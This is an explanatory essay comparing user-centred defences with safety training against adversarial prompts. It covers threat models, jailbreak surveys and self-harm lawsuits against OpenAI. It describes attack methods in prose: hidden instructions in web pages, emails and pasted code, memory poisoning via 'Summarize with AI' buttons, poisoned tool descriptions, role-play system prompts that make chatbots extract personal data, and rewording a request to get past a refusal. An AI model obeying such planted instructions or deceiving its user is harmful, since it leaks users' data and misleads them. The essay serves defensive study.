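# Adversarial prompts as threats to users of AI applications: user-centred defences compared with safety training

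## What an adversarial prompt is and what a threat model specifies

An adversarial prompt is text written to make a language model break its rules or work against the person it serves. A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and predicts piece by piece how the text continues. Chatbots, email assistants and coding tools are built on language models. An adversarial prompt might get a chatbot to explain how to make a drug, even though its developer trained it to refuse. Another might be hidden in an email and cause the recipient's assistant to forward private messages to a stranger.

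Both attacks work through wording alone, but the user is the attacker in the drug case and the victim in the email case, where they may never see the text that caused the harm. A defence that suits one case can be useless in the other. For example, asking users to approve an answer doesn't stop a user who is trying to get that answer. Security researchers therefore start from a threat model, a statement of who attacks, what they want, what they can do, whom they harm and which parts of the system the defender trusts.

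### How an application assembles its input

When a user types a message into a deployed chatbot application, the software around the model builds a much longer text to send to the model, and the user's message may be a small part of it.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) illustrates this with a financial assistant in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. In the system prompt, which contains standing instructions, the developer tells the model to be a helpful, concise financial assistant. A user asks for a company's net income in the first quarter of 2020. The software searches a store of documents and copies those that look relevant, such as the company's results announcement, into the model's input. When the user follows up with a question about cash flow, the software also includes the earlier exchange. Some applications also add memory, which is text saved from earlier sessions.

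An agent is an application in which a language model runs in a loop and takes actions through tools such as email, files or a browser. The model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. Ordinary software carries out the request and appends the result to the input, and the model then runs again on the longer text. Developer documentation from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows one turn of the loop with a question about the weather in Tokyo. The conversation contains the model's note that it needs the weather tool, the call with "Tokyo" filled in, and the tool's reply, which gives a temperature of 20 and sunny weather. A single function converts all of this into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The software developer Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything ends up "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

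Developers use role tags to mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message or a tool's reply begins, and each role has a rank. These tags can be coarse. In a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) described the user role as covering input from end users and also as "a catch-all for data", so a stranger's document could arrive under the same label as the user's own words. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from 2026, describes a "Chain of Command" that gives every instruction an authority level, which is used when instructions from the company, a developer and a user conflict. The model has to apply this ranking itself, because no separate mechanism inside it enforces the ranking.

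In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of the tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same each time, the classifier could learn only from the tag's effect on that activity. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening, with the whole conversation, including the model's private reasoning, placed inside the user's tags. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, the classifier rated the reasoning passages 85% likely to be the model's own reasoning and 2% likely to be user text. The style of the writing had outweighed the tag, and the researchers found the same pattern in other models. Role confusion, as measured by the classifier, also predicted whether attacks succeeded.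 Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send data to an outsider, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Databases have a related weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a name, and the database runs it. Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, based it on SQL injection, and NIST also draws the parallel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests a similar fix. Developers can use a parameterised query to pass a database the command and the value separately, and the database will then never run the value as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. Inside it, he writes, "there is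 only ever 'next token'", and he thinks a complete fix may never come.

Attacks can fail despite the missing boundary. In a July 2026 test that Willison (2026) describes, none of 720 injection attempts worked against three recent Anthropic models running in the auto mode of the company's coding agent. But resistance inside the model is measured as a rate, which covers only the attacks that somebody has tried, whereas a parameterised query prevents injection whatever the attacker types.

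### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Safety training changes the model itself so that it refuses harmful requests and ignores injected instructions. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Prompt injection gets an application to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. The injection is direct if the attacker enters the text into the application, and indirect if the attacker plants it in content that the model reads for the user, such as a web page, email or file.

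Research on indirect injection dates from early 2023. Earlier work on adversarial prompts had assumed that the person prompting the model was the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that text planted by someone else could take control of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and of tools that complete programmers' code. They also noted that if the application copies planted text into memory, the text returns in later sessions.

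*An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example of indirect prompt injection. Someone writes, in white letters on a white web page, that a language model should reply only in emojis. When a visitor asks a browser assistant to analyse the page, the assistant reads the invisible line with the rest of the page and answers in emojis. The example shows why it matters who wrote the instruction, since it came from the page's author and left the visitor, who wanted an analysis, worse off.

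Now suppose the visitor types the same sentence. Its wording alone doesn't show whether it is an attack, or what kind. Sent to a general chatbot, it is an ordinary request and harms nobody. Sent to a bank's customer-service assistant whose developer has asked for plain sentences, it is a very mild direct injection if the assistant obeys, and this time the bank is the one wronged. If a company had trained its model never to use emojis, a version of the request that got the model to use them anyway would be a jailbreak.

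The literature uses these words more loosely. Rossi and colleagues classify jailbreaks as direct injections and report that online forums treat the two terms as near synonyms. NIST counts a jailbreak as one type of "direct prompting attack", its name for any attack by the system's primary user. Willison insists on separating jailbreaking from injection because developers who equate them think of a chatbot embarrassing its vendor, decide that this isn't their problem, and leave their own users exposed.

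Calling something a jailbreak also assumes that it broke a rule, and people can disagree about what the rule was. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the reason to be a suspected jailbreak of Fable 5. Willison (2026) relays an account from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the government's report. The people behind the report had given the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and with some manual work they turned its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris thought the model was doing defensive work as intended, but someone who thinks the rule forbids any help in locating flaws would call it a jailbreak.

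### The five parts of a threat model

In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) describe a threat model as covering the risks under evaluation and the actions and information available to the adversary. These cover the attacker's goal and capabilities. The emoji example shows why a threat model for an application with users also needs to specify who the attacker is, who the victim is, and which parts of the system the defender assumes will work as intended.

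NIST sorts attackers' goals into four groups: making a system unavailable, making it produce what the attacker wants instead of its intended output, extracting private information, and getting past restrictions on what it may produce. It also lists four capabilities. The two that matter most for adversarial prompts are query access, the ability to send the application messages, and resource control, the ability to alter a document or page that the model will later read. The other two, tampering with training data and altering the model itself, require more than a prompt. Verma and colleagues expect attacks on the training process to come from insiders or intelligence agencies, whereas anyone can type into a chat box.

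The two cases from the start of this section fill in as follows.

| | A user wants forbidden content | A stranger wants a user's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | The person at the keyboard | Someone with no access to the user's account |
| Goal | An answer that the developer trained the model to refuse | Private messages, files or passwords |
| Capabilities | Query access: can send any message, read the reply and try again | Resource control: can write a page, email or file that the model will read |
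| Victim | Anyone the content helps to harm, and the developer | The user |
| Trusted parts | The developer's instructions and the software around the model | The same, and the user |

What a defence must detect depends on whether the user is the attacker or the target. When a user wants forbidden content, the subject of the request is a good clue, since few people have an innocent need for a drug recipe. The subject is a poor clue when a stranger wants data, because users ask their assistants to forward emails every day. Only the source of such an instruction makes it an attack, and Ye and colleagues found that models are bad at tracking source.

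Some cases fit more than one column. An attacker can persuade a user to paste in a prompt from a website, so that the victim delivers the attack. Greshake and colleagues call this user-driven injection. A user who jailbreaks a model for private reasons may also be the person its answer harms.

Neither column of the table lists the model among the trusted parts, though a developer confident in the model's safety training might add it. NIST describes the opposite approach, in which designers assume that a model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach it, and design the rest of the system so that this does little damage. Verma and colleagues likewise want testers to attack the whole application, because retrieval systems, filters and tools all affect what an attacker can achieve, and the model's refusal rate alone doesn't measure their effects.

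### Where a defence can sit

Some defences rely on the user. The application may show a warning or an approval prompt, which is a dialog where the user allows or denies one action before it runs. It may also let the user set a standing rule for a class of actions, such as never sending money. Users can also be educated about risks. Willison tells them to avoid any combination of tools that gives an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, because a planted instruction can then make the agent send the data out. All of these defences assume the user is on the defender's side, and warnings and approval prompts also require the user's attention.

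Safety training puts the defence in the model. It can address both columns of the table, because a developer can train a model both to refuse certain subjects and to rank instructions by source. Users don't have to do anything, and the defence is present in every application that uses the model. Its weakness is that the model receives all text in a single stream, so it has to infer who wrote each part from evidence that an attacker can imitate.

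The remaining place for a defence is between the model and its actions. An automated reviewer (a separate model or classifier) can allow or block each tool call in the user's place. Fixed limits in ordinary code can block some calls regardless of what the model writes. David C favours fixed limits, and describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy": a component with its own privileges, which an outsider can manipulate it into using. On that view, while an assistant is reading email from strangers, it should not have access to tools that they could abuse. This restricts what the assistant can do. Limits on tool calls also don't stop a jailbreak that only produces text, although a classifier that reads the model's output may catch it.

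An application can use all of these together, but their supporters disagree about which one it should rely on most. The question is how much protection each can provide, and against which attackers.

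## When the user is the attacker

Most research on jailbreaks assumes that the user is the attacker. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this threat model in detail in *Don't Listen To Me*. Their attacker has the same query access as any customer and wants forbidden output such as phishing emails, misinformation or malware. The researchers knew of no universal standard for harmful output, so they used OpenAI's usage policy as their definition and wrote 161 test questions that violate it.

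Under this threat model, a defence works if it prevents breaches of the provider's policy. The people a breach would harm are mostly outside the conversation, like the person who opens a phishing email. Yu and colleagues specify the target model, its defences, and the attacker's goal and access, but not the victim.

### The case for treating the user as an adversary

The best argument for treating the user as the attacker is that users can't consent to harm on other people's behalf. A user might reasonably accept a risk to themselves, but the recipient of a phishing email never sees the conversation that produced it and has no chance to object. The developer also can't count on a malicious user to heed a warning or an approval prompt, and so has to rely on refusal training and controls around the model.

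Jailbreaking also takes little skill, or at least did with earlier models. Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked them to get GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to write a believable fake news story. All had used ChatGPT before, and half were novices at jailbreaking, meaning they rated their knowledge of it at five or less out of ten. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked, and half of the novices and half of the others could ask ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

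Thirty-nine of the 46 novices began by simply asking for the story, and the model refused every time. Small changes of wording also failed. But many novices later found an approach that worked, and their ideas were more varied than those of the self-described experts, who tended to copy prompts already in circulation. The experts got more detailed stories and succeeded more often, while some novices never succeeded. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference.

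People who find a working prompt can also share it. The same researchers collected 448 jailbreak prompts from websites, Reddit and Discord. They then built a system in which one language model reworked failed prompts until they succeeded against another, and it worked for 729 of 766 prompts. These success rates were measured on models that developers have long since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how often an amateur would succeed today. They still explain why researchers came to picture the attacker as an ordinary customer with time to spare.

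In open comments afterwards, 33 of the 92 participants said they were astonished that someone could manipulate a seemingly secure model into harmful behaviour, and 53 said that stronger security measures and regulation were urgent. Only eight reported trusting the model less, but that figure probably understates the effect because it counts only people who brought up trust unprompted. The researchers hadn't asked about trust beforehand, so they couldn't measure how far it fell.

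Recent lawsuits show how serious the harm to outsiders can be. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families of the dead and injured filed seven suits against OpenAI. Michigan Public (2026) reports their claim that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and didn't tell the authorities. OpenAI faces three more suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss those three, arguing that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime.

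These cases support the view that a user can be dangerous to others, but they aren't evidence about jailbreaks. The families in the Tumbler Ridge suits fault OpenAI for staying silent after it detected a danger, and better refusals wouldn't have addressed that complaint.

### Who tries to get round refusals, and why

Counting every jailbreaker as an attacker would mean counting a great many people. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of UK chatbot users from June and July 2024. The survey screened 3,270 adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and found 1,166 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Removing incomplete and careless responses left 906 people for analysis.

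People can jailbreak a chatbot without knowing the word "jailbreak", so the questions did not use the term. Participants first said whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused them something, and how they could tell. Those who had been refused then said whether they had ever tried to get the chatbot to comply anyway, and why.

About a quarter of the sample, 231 people, had tried to get past a refusal, half of them several times. Most participants had never met a refusal and so had no reason to try. Among those who had met one, about two in three tried to get past it.

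Participants could choose more than one of three motives, which were about equally common: 129 people wanted to explore what the chatbot could do, 121 did it for fun and 120 wanted specific information. One person was writing a book with the chatbot's help and needed a gory scene. Another believed that the chatbot had misread the request and that they were "doing nothing wrong". Men were more likely than women to have tried, but in a regression on age, education, technical confidence and other traits, none of these predicted who would.

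Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this behaviour, and suggest that "exploring a new technology" may often fit better. They argue that providers probably don't need to defend strictly against every case. In some cases, a chatbot could have an "experimental mode" with looser limits, if it told users what the mode was. They still want strong safeguards in sensitive settings. A bored employee who tests the limits of a company chatbot could end up reading the payroll, and the provider may not be able to distinguish playing around from a real attack.

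The survey can't show how many jailbreakers mean harm. Respondents could report a malicious motive only by writing it under "other", and few people would admit to one. Someone who wanted "specific information" could be a novelist or a would-be poisoner. The definition was also broad enough to include someone who rephrased an innocent question after a mistaken refusal, and the researchers counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. The survey does establish that trying again after a refusal is normal behaviour, and a provider that treated it as proof of hostility would be accusing about a quarter of its regular users.

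### When the attacker is also the victim

A person in distress may ask a chatbot how to harm themselves, be refused, and find a way around the refusal. This is a jailbreak by the definitions used so far, but the attacker is also the victim. *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'* (2025) examines jailbreaks in this setting.

This weakens the argument from consent, since no outsider bears the direct risk. Few people would conclude that the provider should therefore comply, because someone in a crisis may want something they wouldn't want a week later. But treating the person purely as an adversary is also a mistake. A company that catches a fraudster can close the account and consider the matter finished. If it does the same to a suicidal teenager, it withholds the information but also loses its chance to direct them to help.

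The framing also affects who gets the blame. Treating the user as an attacker who defeated a safeguard makes the provider look like another injured party, while treating the user as someone the safeguard existed to protect makes the provider look more responsible for the safeguard's failure. OpenAI and a growing number of families are now arguing over this in court.

### The lawsuits over self-harm

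Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (complaint quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their argument that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations, redirected him to help or flagged his messages for human review. They also allege that the company already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm.

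OpenAI replied in a November 2025 filing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, its lawyers argued that Raine had deliberately worked around the safety filters, disguised his intentions and broken the terms of use. They said the chatbot had pointed him to support more than 100 times. They also disputed the cause of his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), they cited his statements to the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context, and that the company gave the court the transcripts.

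The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that OpenAI was trying to shift blame onto a teenager for interactions its own programming had made possible, Storyboard18 reports. The family also accuses the company of releasing GPT-4o, the model the teenager used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals is evidence that a safeguard was operating, but it also suggests that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger while the conversations continued, which is close to what the parents allege. If Raine did disguise his intentions, however, some of the worst replies may have followed requests that looked harmless, and the intent behind such requests can be impossible to tell from the text.

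In a filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI's lawyers attribute the harm partly to "misuse" and "unforeseeable use". The success of this defence may depend on whether the use was unforeseeable. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes courts that ask whether particular software features resemble design choices that product law already covers. The guide's list includes warnings, defaults, safeguards and foreseeable misuse. OpenAI's terms of use already told users not to bypass its protections, so the company evidently expected some of them to try, and the families can use that against it. OpenAI can answer that this is different from foreseeing what a particular user will do.

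The parties also disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside the stricter standards of product liability law. The families say that the company designed it to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this is a product defect. In an earlier case against another chatbot company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let claims about defective design and missing warnings proceed in 2025 but left the product question open, and both sides then settled. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which describes that case, noted in early 2026 that the court in the Raine case hadn't yet resolved duty, defect or causation.

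In February 2026 the California Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). In April a federal judge also refused to throw out a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The ruling was procedural. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that a separate state lawsuit over the same deaths should end the federal one, but did not decide who was at fault.

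Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, four months after Florida did. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states also allege that some of its guardrails are easy to bypass. OpenAI argues that Raine was responsible because he got past its safeguards, whereas the states treat weak safeguards as evidence that the company misled the public.

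One of the newest private lawsuits, over the death of Mathias Habib, doesn't fit the jailbreak framing. Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to the San Francisco Focal, his family alleges that he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts and asked it whether he should kill himself. They say it romanticised death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the chatbot had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. If these claims are accurate, Habib did not disguise his suicidal thoughts, and the safeguards failed without anyone attacking them.

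### Refusals, referrals and controls for younger users

Some measures take account of the possibility that the person who gets past a refusal is curious, mistaken or in danger.

**Refusals that explain.** A bare refusal leaves the user to guess what went wrong. A better one states which part of the request the model won't help with and offers a safe alternative close to it. The novelist might get the same scene with less gore, and the user whose request the chatbot misread could correct the mistake. Grosse and Ebert's survey gives indirect support for this. Some participants recognised a refusal because the chatbot displayed its policy, but others saw only an error message or got no answer. Some of those who tried again may only have needed a reason or a workable alternative. The survey didn't compare different kinds of refusal, so it doesn't show whether explanations reduce the number of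 attempts.

If a chatbot tells a determined attacker exactly which part of a request caused a refusal, he also learns what to disguise. It is probably worth explaining more about the refusal of a violent scene in a novel than about the refusal of a request involving a weapon, since a mistake over the scene does little damage. For self-harm, the model can explain its concern for the user and offer support without discussing what kind of request it would have answered.

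**Crisis referral.** When a conversation shows signs of suicidal thinking, the application can give the user a helpline number and encourage them to contact someone they trust. This suits cases where the attacker is also the victim, because it responds to the danger even if the user is trying to defeat the safeguard. But the user still has to seek help, and may be in no state to do so. Adam Raine died by suicide even though, by OpenAI's account, ChatGPT had referred him to help more than 100 times.

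That is one case, and lawsuits are a poor guide to how well referral works overall, because a person who called a helpline and recovered has no reason to sue. To measure the effect, researchers would have to follow users after a referral and compare them with similar users who received a different response. The Raine case does suggest that an application shouldn't keep repeating a referral that has evidently had no effect. In their complaint, the parents name two stronger steps, ending the conversation and passing it to a human reviewer. After the suit, OpenAI promised better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services and close contacts, according to the Los Angeles Times.

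Bringing in another person depends less on the user's judgement, but the user loses some privacy, and people who fear exposure may stop confiding in the chatbot or learn to hide what they mean. Whom to contact depends on the threat model. A friend or a crisis line may be right for someone who is a danger to themselves, whereas the families in Tumbler Ridge wanted OpenAI to call the police.

**Age-based settings.** An application can apply stricter limits to users it believes to be minors, such as refusing romantic role-play or responding sooner to signs of distress. The limits help only if the application gets the age right. A child can enter a false birth date, and a system that estimates age from behaviour will misjudge some adults and some children. The state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of failing to take appropriate steps to find out whether its users are children.

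Even perfect age checks would miss many of the people in these cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a breakdown from the motion to coordinate the California suits. Five of the eight cases were wrongful death claims over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Settings for minors could have applied to only two of them. Five lawsuits are no basis for estimating who is at risk in general, but they show that adults need protection too.

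**Parental controls.** These let a parent manage a child's account, for example by limiting when the child can use it, choosing which features are available or receiving an alert if the application detects signs of a crisis. They move part of the decision from a user who may want to get past a safeguard to an adult who doesn't, but that adult has to see a reason to set them up. Mathias Habib had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, and his father told reporters, "We felt that our son is totally safe." His family wouldn't have set up a control that a parent has to seek out. One that is on by default for every minor might have applied to his account, though that would again depend on the application correctly identifying his age.

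The lawsuits may produce better evidence on all of these measures. Chambers notes that even companies that win such cases can face extensive discovery and have to hand over internal documents about design decisions, testing and risk assessments. OpenAI's could include records of how often users followed a referral and how often its safeguards missed a child.

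## When the user is the target

The case for refusals rested partly on consent, because users can't accept a risk on a stranger's behalf. When the user is the target, the risk is their own, but they usually don't know about it and so can't accept it either. For example, someone who asks an assistant to summarise an email hasn't agreed to any instructions the sender hid in it.

An attacker may use the assistant to take something from the user, such as a file or a payment. The attacker may also use it to mislead the user into making a damaging choice, such as buying an inferior product or hiring the wrong candidate. The assistant is useful to the attacker because it has access to the user's accounts and the user believes what it says.

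The attacker's route determines how much of the system the defender can trust. The user's own message is unsafe if they paste in a stranger's prompt, and the system prompt is unsafe if the developer is the attacker.

### A prompt copied from the internet

People who want better results from a chatbot often look for ready-made prompts online, and an attacker can publish a malicious one. User-driven injection of this kind relies on social engineering, such as the helpful-looking guidance or false promises that Rossi and colleagues describe.

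An attacker can plant a line in a prompt that looks useful, or in a long text that a user might want to ask about. If the user pastes in the text without noticing the line, the model receives that line tagged as user input. A model that ranks instructions by source will therefore give the attacker's line the user's full authority.

In *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, Schwartzman (2024) demonstrated the attack on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He buried an instruction in a large piece of ordinary code. When a user pasted the code into ChatGPT, the model opened a web page, and its choice of page revealed the user's age group to the page's owner. To prevent such leaks, OpenAI had already restricted which addresses the model would open, but Schwartzman found a way round the restriction. ChatGPT displayed a small notice that it had opened a page, but only after the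 data had been sent.

He reported the problem to OpenAI through its bug-reporting service, which classed it as not applicable. A Japanese government-backed security agency told him it couldn't act, roughly because OpenAI's terms make users solely responsible for what they put into ChatGPT. Holding users responsible assumes that they know what they are entering, and this attack prevents them from knowing.

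Rossi and colleagues advise people to treat a copied prompt like a copied script, by understanding roughly what each line does before running it and checking that every instruction makes sense for the task. This is reasonable for a ten-line prompt but much less useful for a large block of code, since people often paste code into a chatbot because they don't understand it. The advice also rests on an analogy with malware rather than an experiment. Rossi and colleagues didn't test user-driven injection, because they would have had to trick people who didn't know the purpose of the study.

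Schwartzman also compares pasting a prompt to running a file, and wants the public to understand the comparison. But two of his suggestions would change the application instead. It could ask for confirmation before opening any link, or refuse to open links whenever the message contains pasted text.

### Hidden text in a page or email

As in the emoji example, the user sees an ordinary page while the model also reads the hidden text, because it usually receives the page's underlying text or a simplified version of it.

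Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, used this gap to take a made-up user's birthday from ChatGPT, which had it stored in memory. In their scenario, the user finds a blog through a search engine and asks ChatGPT to summarise it. According to the server log, ChatGPT fetched the blog, then a page of instructions, then an address containing the birthday, all in five seconds. The last request gave the attacker the birthday, because a server's owner can read every address that visitors request.

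The researchers ran this as a proof of concept and gave no success rate for the whole sequence. They measured only the injection step, on a slightly newer version of ChatGPT. An older technique succeeded in 4 of 136 attempts, and theirs succeeded in 121 of 168. A model's record of resisting known wording is therefore weak evidence that it will resist new wording. Their technique requires the attacker to guess roughly what the user will ask for, but common requests such as "summarise this page" are easy to guess.

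An attacker who uses email can choose the victim and doesn't have to wait for a visit. Rossi and colleagues call an injection active if the attacker sends it to the target and passive if the attacker leaves it where a model may find it. Their example of an active injection is an email to a customer-service address that an automated assistant answers. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attack may succeed "without any input directly from the user". An assistant that drafts replies as mail arrives could be vulnerable in this way.

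### Poisoned memory

An instruction that reaches an assistant's memory can influence answers long after the user has forgotten the page or link it came from.

In February 2026 Microsoft described companies that were using prefilled prompts for advertising. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The visitor saw a button and then a summary, but lost impartial advice when they asked the assistant to recommend a product, perhaps weeks later.

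Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools generate the links, and the makers of these tools market them as a way to make a site more visible to AI.

These attempts targeted real users, but Microsoft didn't measure how many recommendations changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The company's story of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after clicking such a button is an invented example.

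Users can check for attacks that take this route. Hovering over the button shows an address containing the whole prompt, and most assistants have a settings page that lists saved memories. An unfamiliar entry is much easier to spot than white text on a white page. But users have to think to look, and Microsoft doubts that most people would know how to check or repair a poisoned memory.

An attacker can also use memory to steal facts that the assistant doesn't yet have. Schwartzman describes a two-part attack in which one injection gets the assistant to save a personal detail whenever the user mentions it, and another collects the detail a month later.

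### A misleading tool description

An agent decides when and how to use a tool by reading a plain-language description, usually written by the tool's maker. The description goes into the model's input with everything else, but users rarely see it.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a travel agent with a poisoned tool description that included a rule for inflating a competitor's price. When participants asked for the best transport option, the agent followed the rule as if it were part of the tool's normal operation. The participants saw a tidy, well-argued comparison with a false price. In real life, such a user would lose money and the competitor would lose a sale.

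This was a laboratory scenario with a tool the researchers had made. A suspicious user could have caught the false price by visiting the competitor's website, but users who check every price by hand gain little from the agent.

### An application built to extract personal data

A developer can also be the attacker. Many platforms let anyone create a chatbot by writing a system prompt for an existing model, and OpenAI's store alone offers more than three million such chatbots. In the system prompt, which users don't see, a malicious developer can instruct a friendly chatbot to collect personal details, and then keep the answers.

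*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) reports an experiment on how well chatbots can be made to extract personal information from users. The models would refuse a plain instruction to ask for this information. The researchers got round the refusal by assigning the model a role, such as a detective, in which asking about people was part of the job. In this kind of jailbreak, the developer writes the prompt and the user is the victim.

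They wrote four system prompts:

- The benign prompt simply asked the model to chat with users.
- The direct prompt told it to ask for personal information at every turn.
- The user-benefit prompt told it to answer the user's question first and then ask.
- The reciprocal prompt added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences, and assurances of confidentiality.

Each prompt ran on three openly available models, making twelve chatbots. The researchers recruited adults online who had used chatbots before and randomly assigned each person to one chatbot. After the researchers excluded careless or incomplete responses, 502 people remained. Participants could talk about anything they liked. They believed the study was about their experience with the chatbot, and learned its real purpose afterwards, when they could withdraw their data. A program then counted the personal details in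 each conversation, using 103 categories.

All three malicious designs collected significantly more information than the benign one, to which most people disclosed almost nothing. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most, with no significant difference between them. Zhan and colleagues had expected the user-benefit version to collect more than the direct one. One possible reason it didn't is that about half of the direct chatbots answered users' questions without being instructed to.

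The reciprocal chatbot collected less information than the direct and user-benefit chatbots but aroused much less suspicion. Participants trusted it about as much as the benign chatbot and were equally unlikely to report giving it false information. By contrast, one person said of a direct chatbot, "I felt like I was being interrogated." The researchers could check some answers against participants' recruitment records and confirmed that 40 people had given false details, 33 of them to a direct or user-benefit chatbot.

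Which chatbot design works best depends on what the attacker wants. Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the clear winner, but the blunter designs produced more data, although more of it was false. The reciprocal result is more worrying for a defence that relies on users' suspicion, because people reacted more to how the chatbot asked than to the fact that it was collecting their details.

The experiment is probably better evidence of how the designs differ than of how large the danger is. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and paid volunteers may be more or less forthcoming than ordinary users. The conversational format itself seems to matter, though. In a separate comparison, only 24% of people disclosed anything on a form that asked for personal data in exchange for a more personalised chat, against more than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot. The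 largest of the three models extracted the most data, and it is small and old by the standards of late 2026.

The researchers want people to learn about these tactics but don't want users to be fully responsible for protecting themselves. They ask developers and others in the industry to do more, for example by building tools that alert people to what they are disclosing.

### Agent-mediated deception

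Li and colleagues use the term agent-mediated deception for attacks that first compromise an agent and then mislead its user through it. They distinguish this from phishing, in which the attacker approaches the victim directly. People may ask whether an unexpected email is safe, but when they have given a job to an agent, they mostly want to know whether the job is done.

The attack abuses the user's trust in three things, which Li and colleagues call trust boundaries.

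One way to target users is to manipulate what the agent perceives. The user assumes the agent is working from genuine information. In one research scenario, a hidden note in a CV pushes a candidate up the ranking that a hiring manager receives. In another, a tampered questionnaire distorts a medical report.

Users also trust the agent's memory to be accurate and to keep separate tasks apart. The researchers broke this trust by poisoning the documents a coding agent consulted, so that it recommended a malicious software package. They also built a secretary agent that leaked private information from one task into an unrelated one.

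Finally, users trust what the agent does, assuming that its tools work properly and that it reports the results faithfully. The example of the travel agent with the inflated price involves this kind of trust.

These categories describe the user's mistaken assumption better than they describe how the attacker gets in. False memories usually begin as something the agent read. For example, Li and colleagues' email scenario starts with a malicious message, but they class it as an attack on memory.

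The researchers tried nine such scenarios on 303 people, few of whom noticed anything wrong. They designed the attacks to work on the agent almost every time (98.9% on GPT-4o) so that every participant would face the same situation. The study therefore measures how people respond to a compromised agent rather than how easily an attacker can compromise one.

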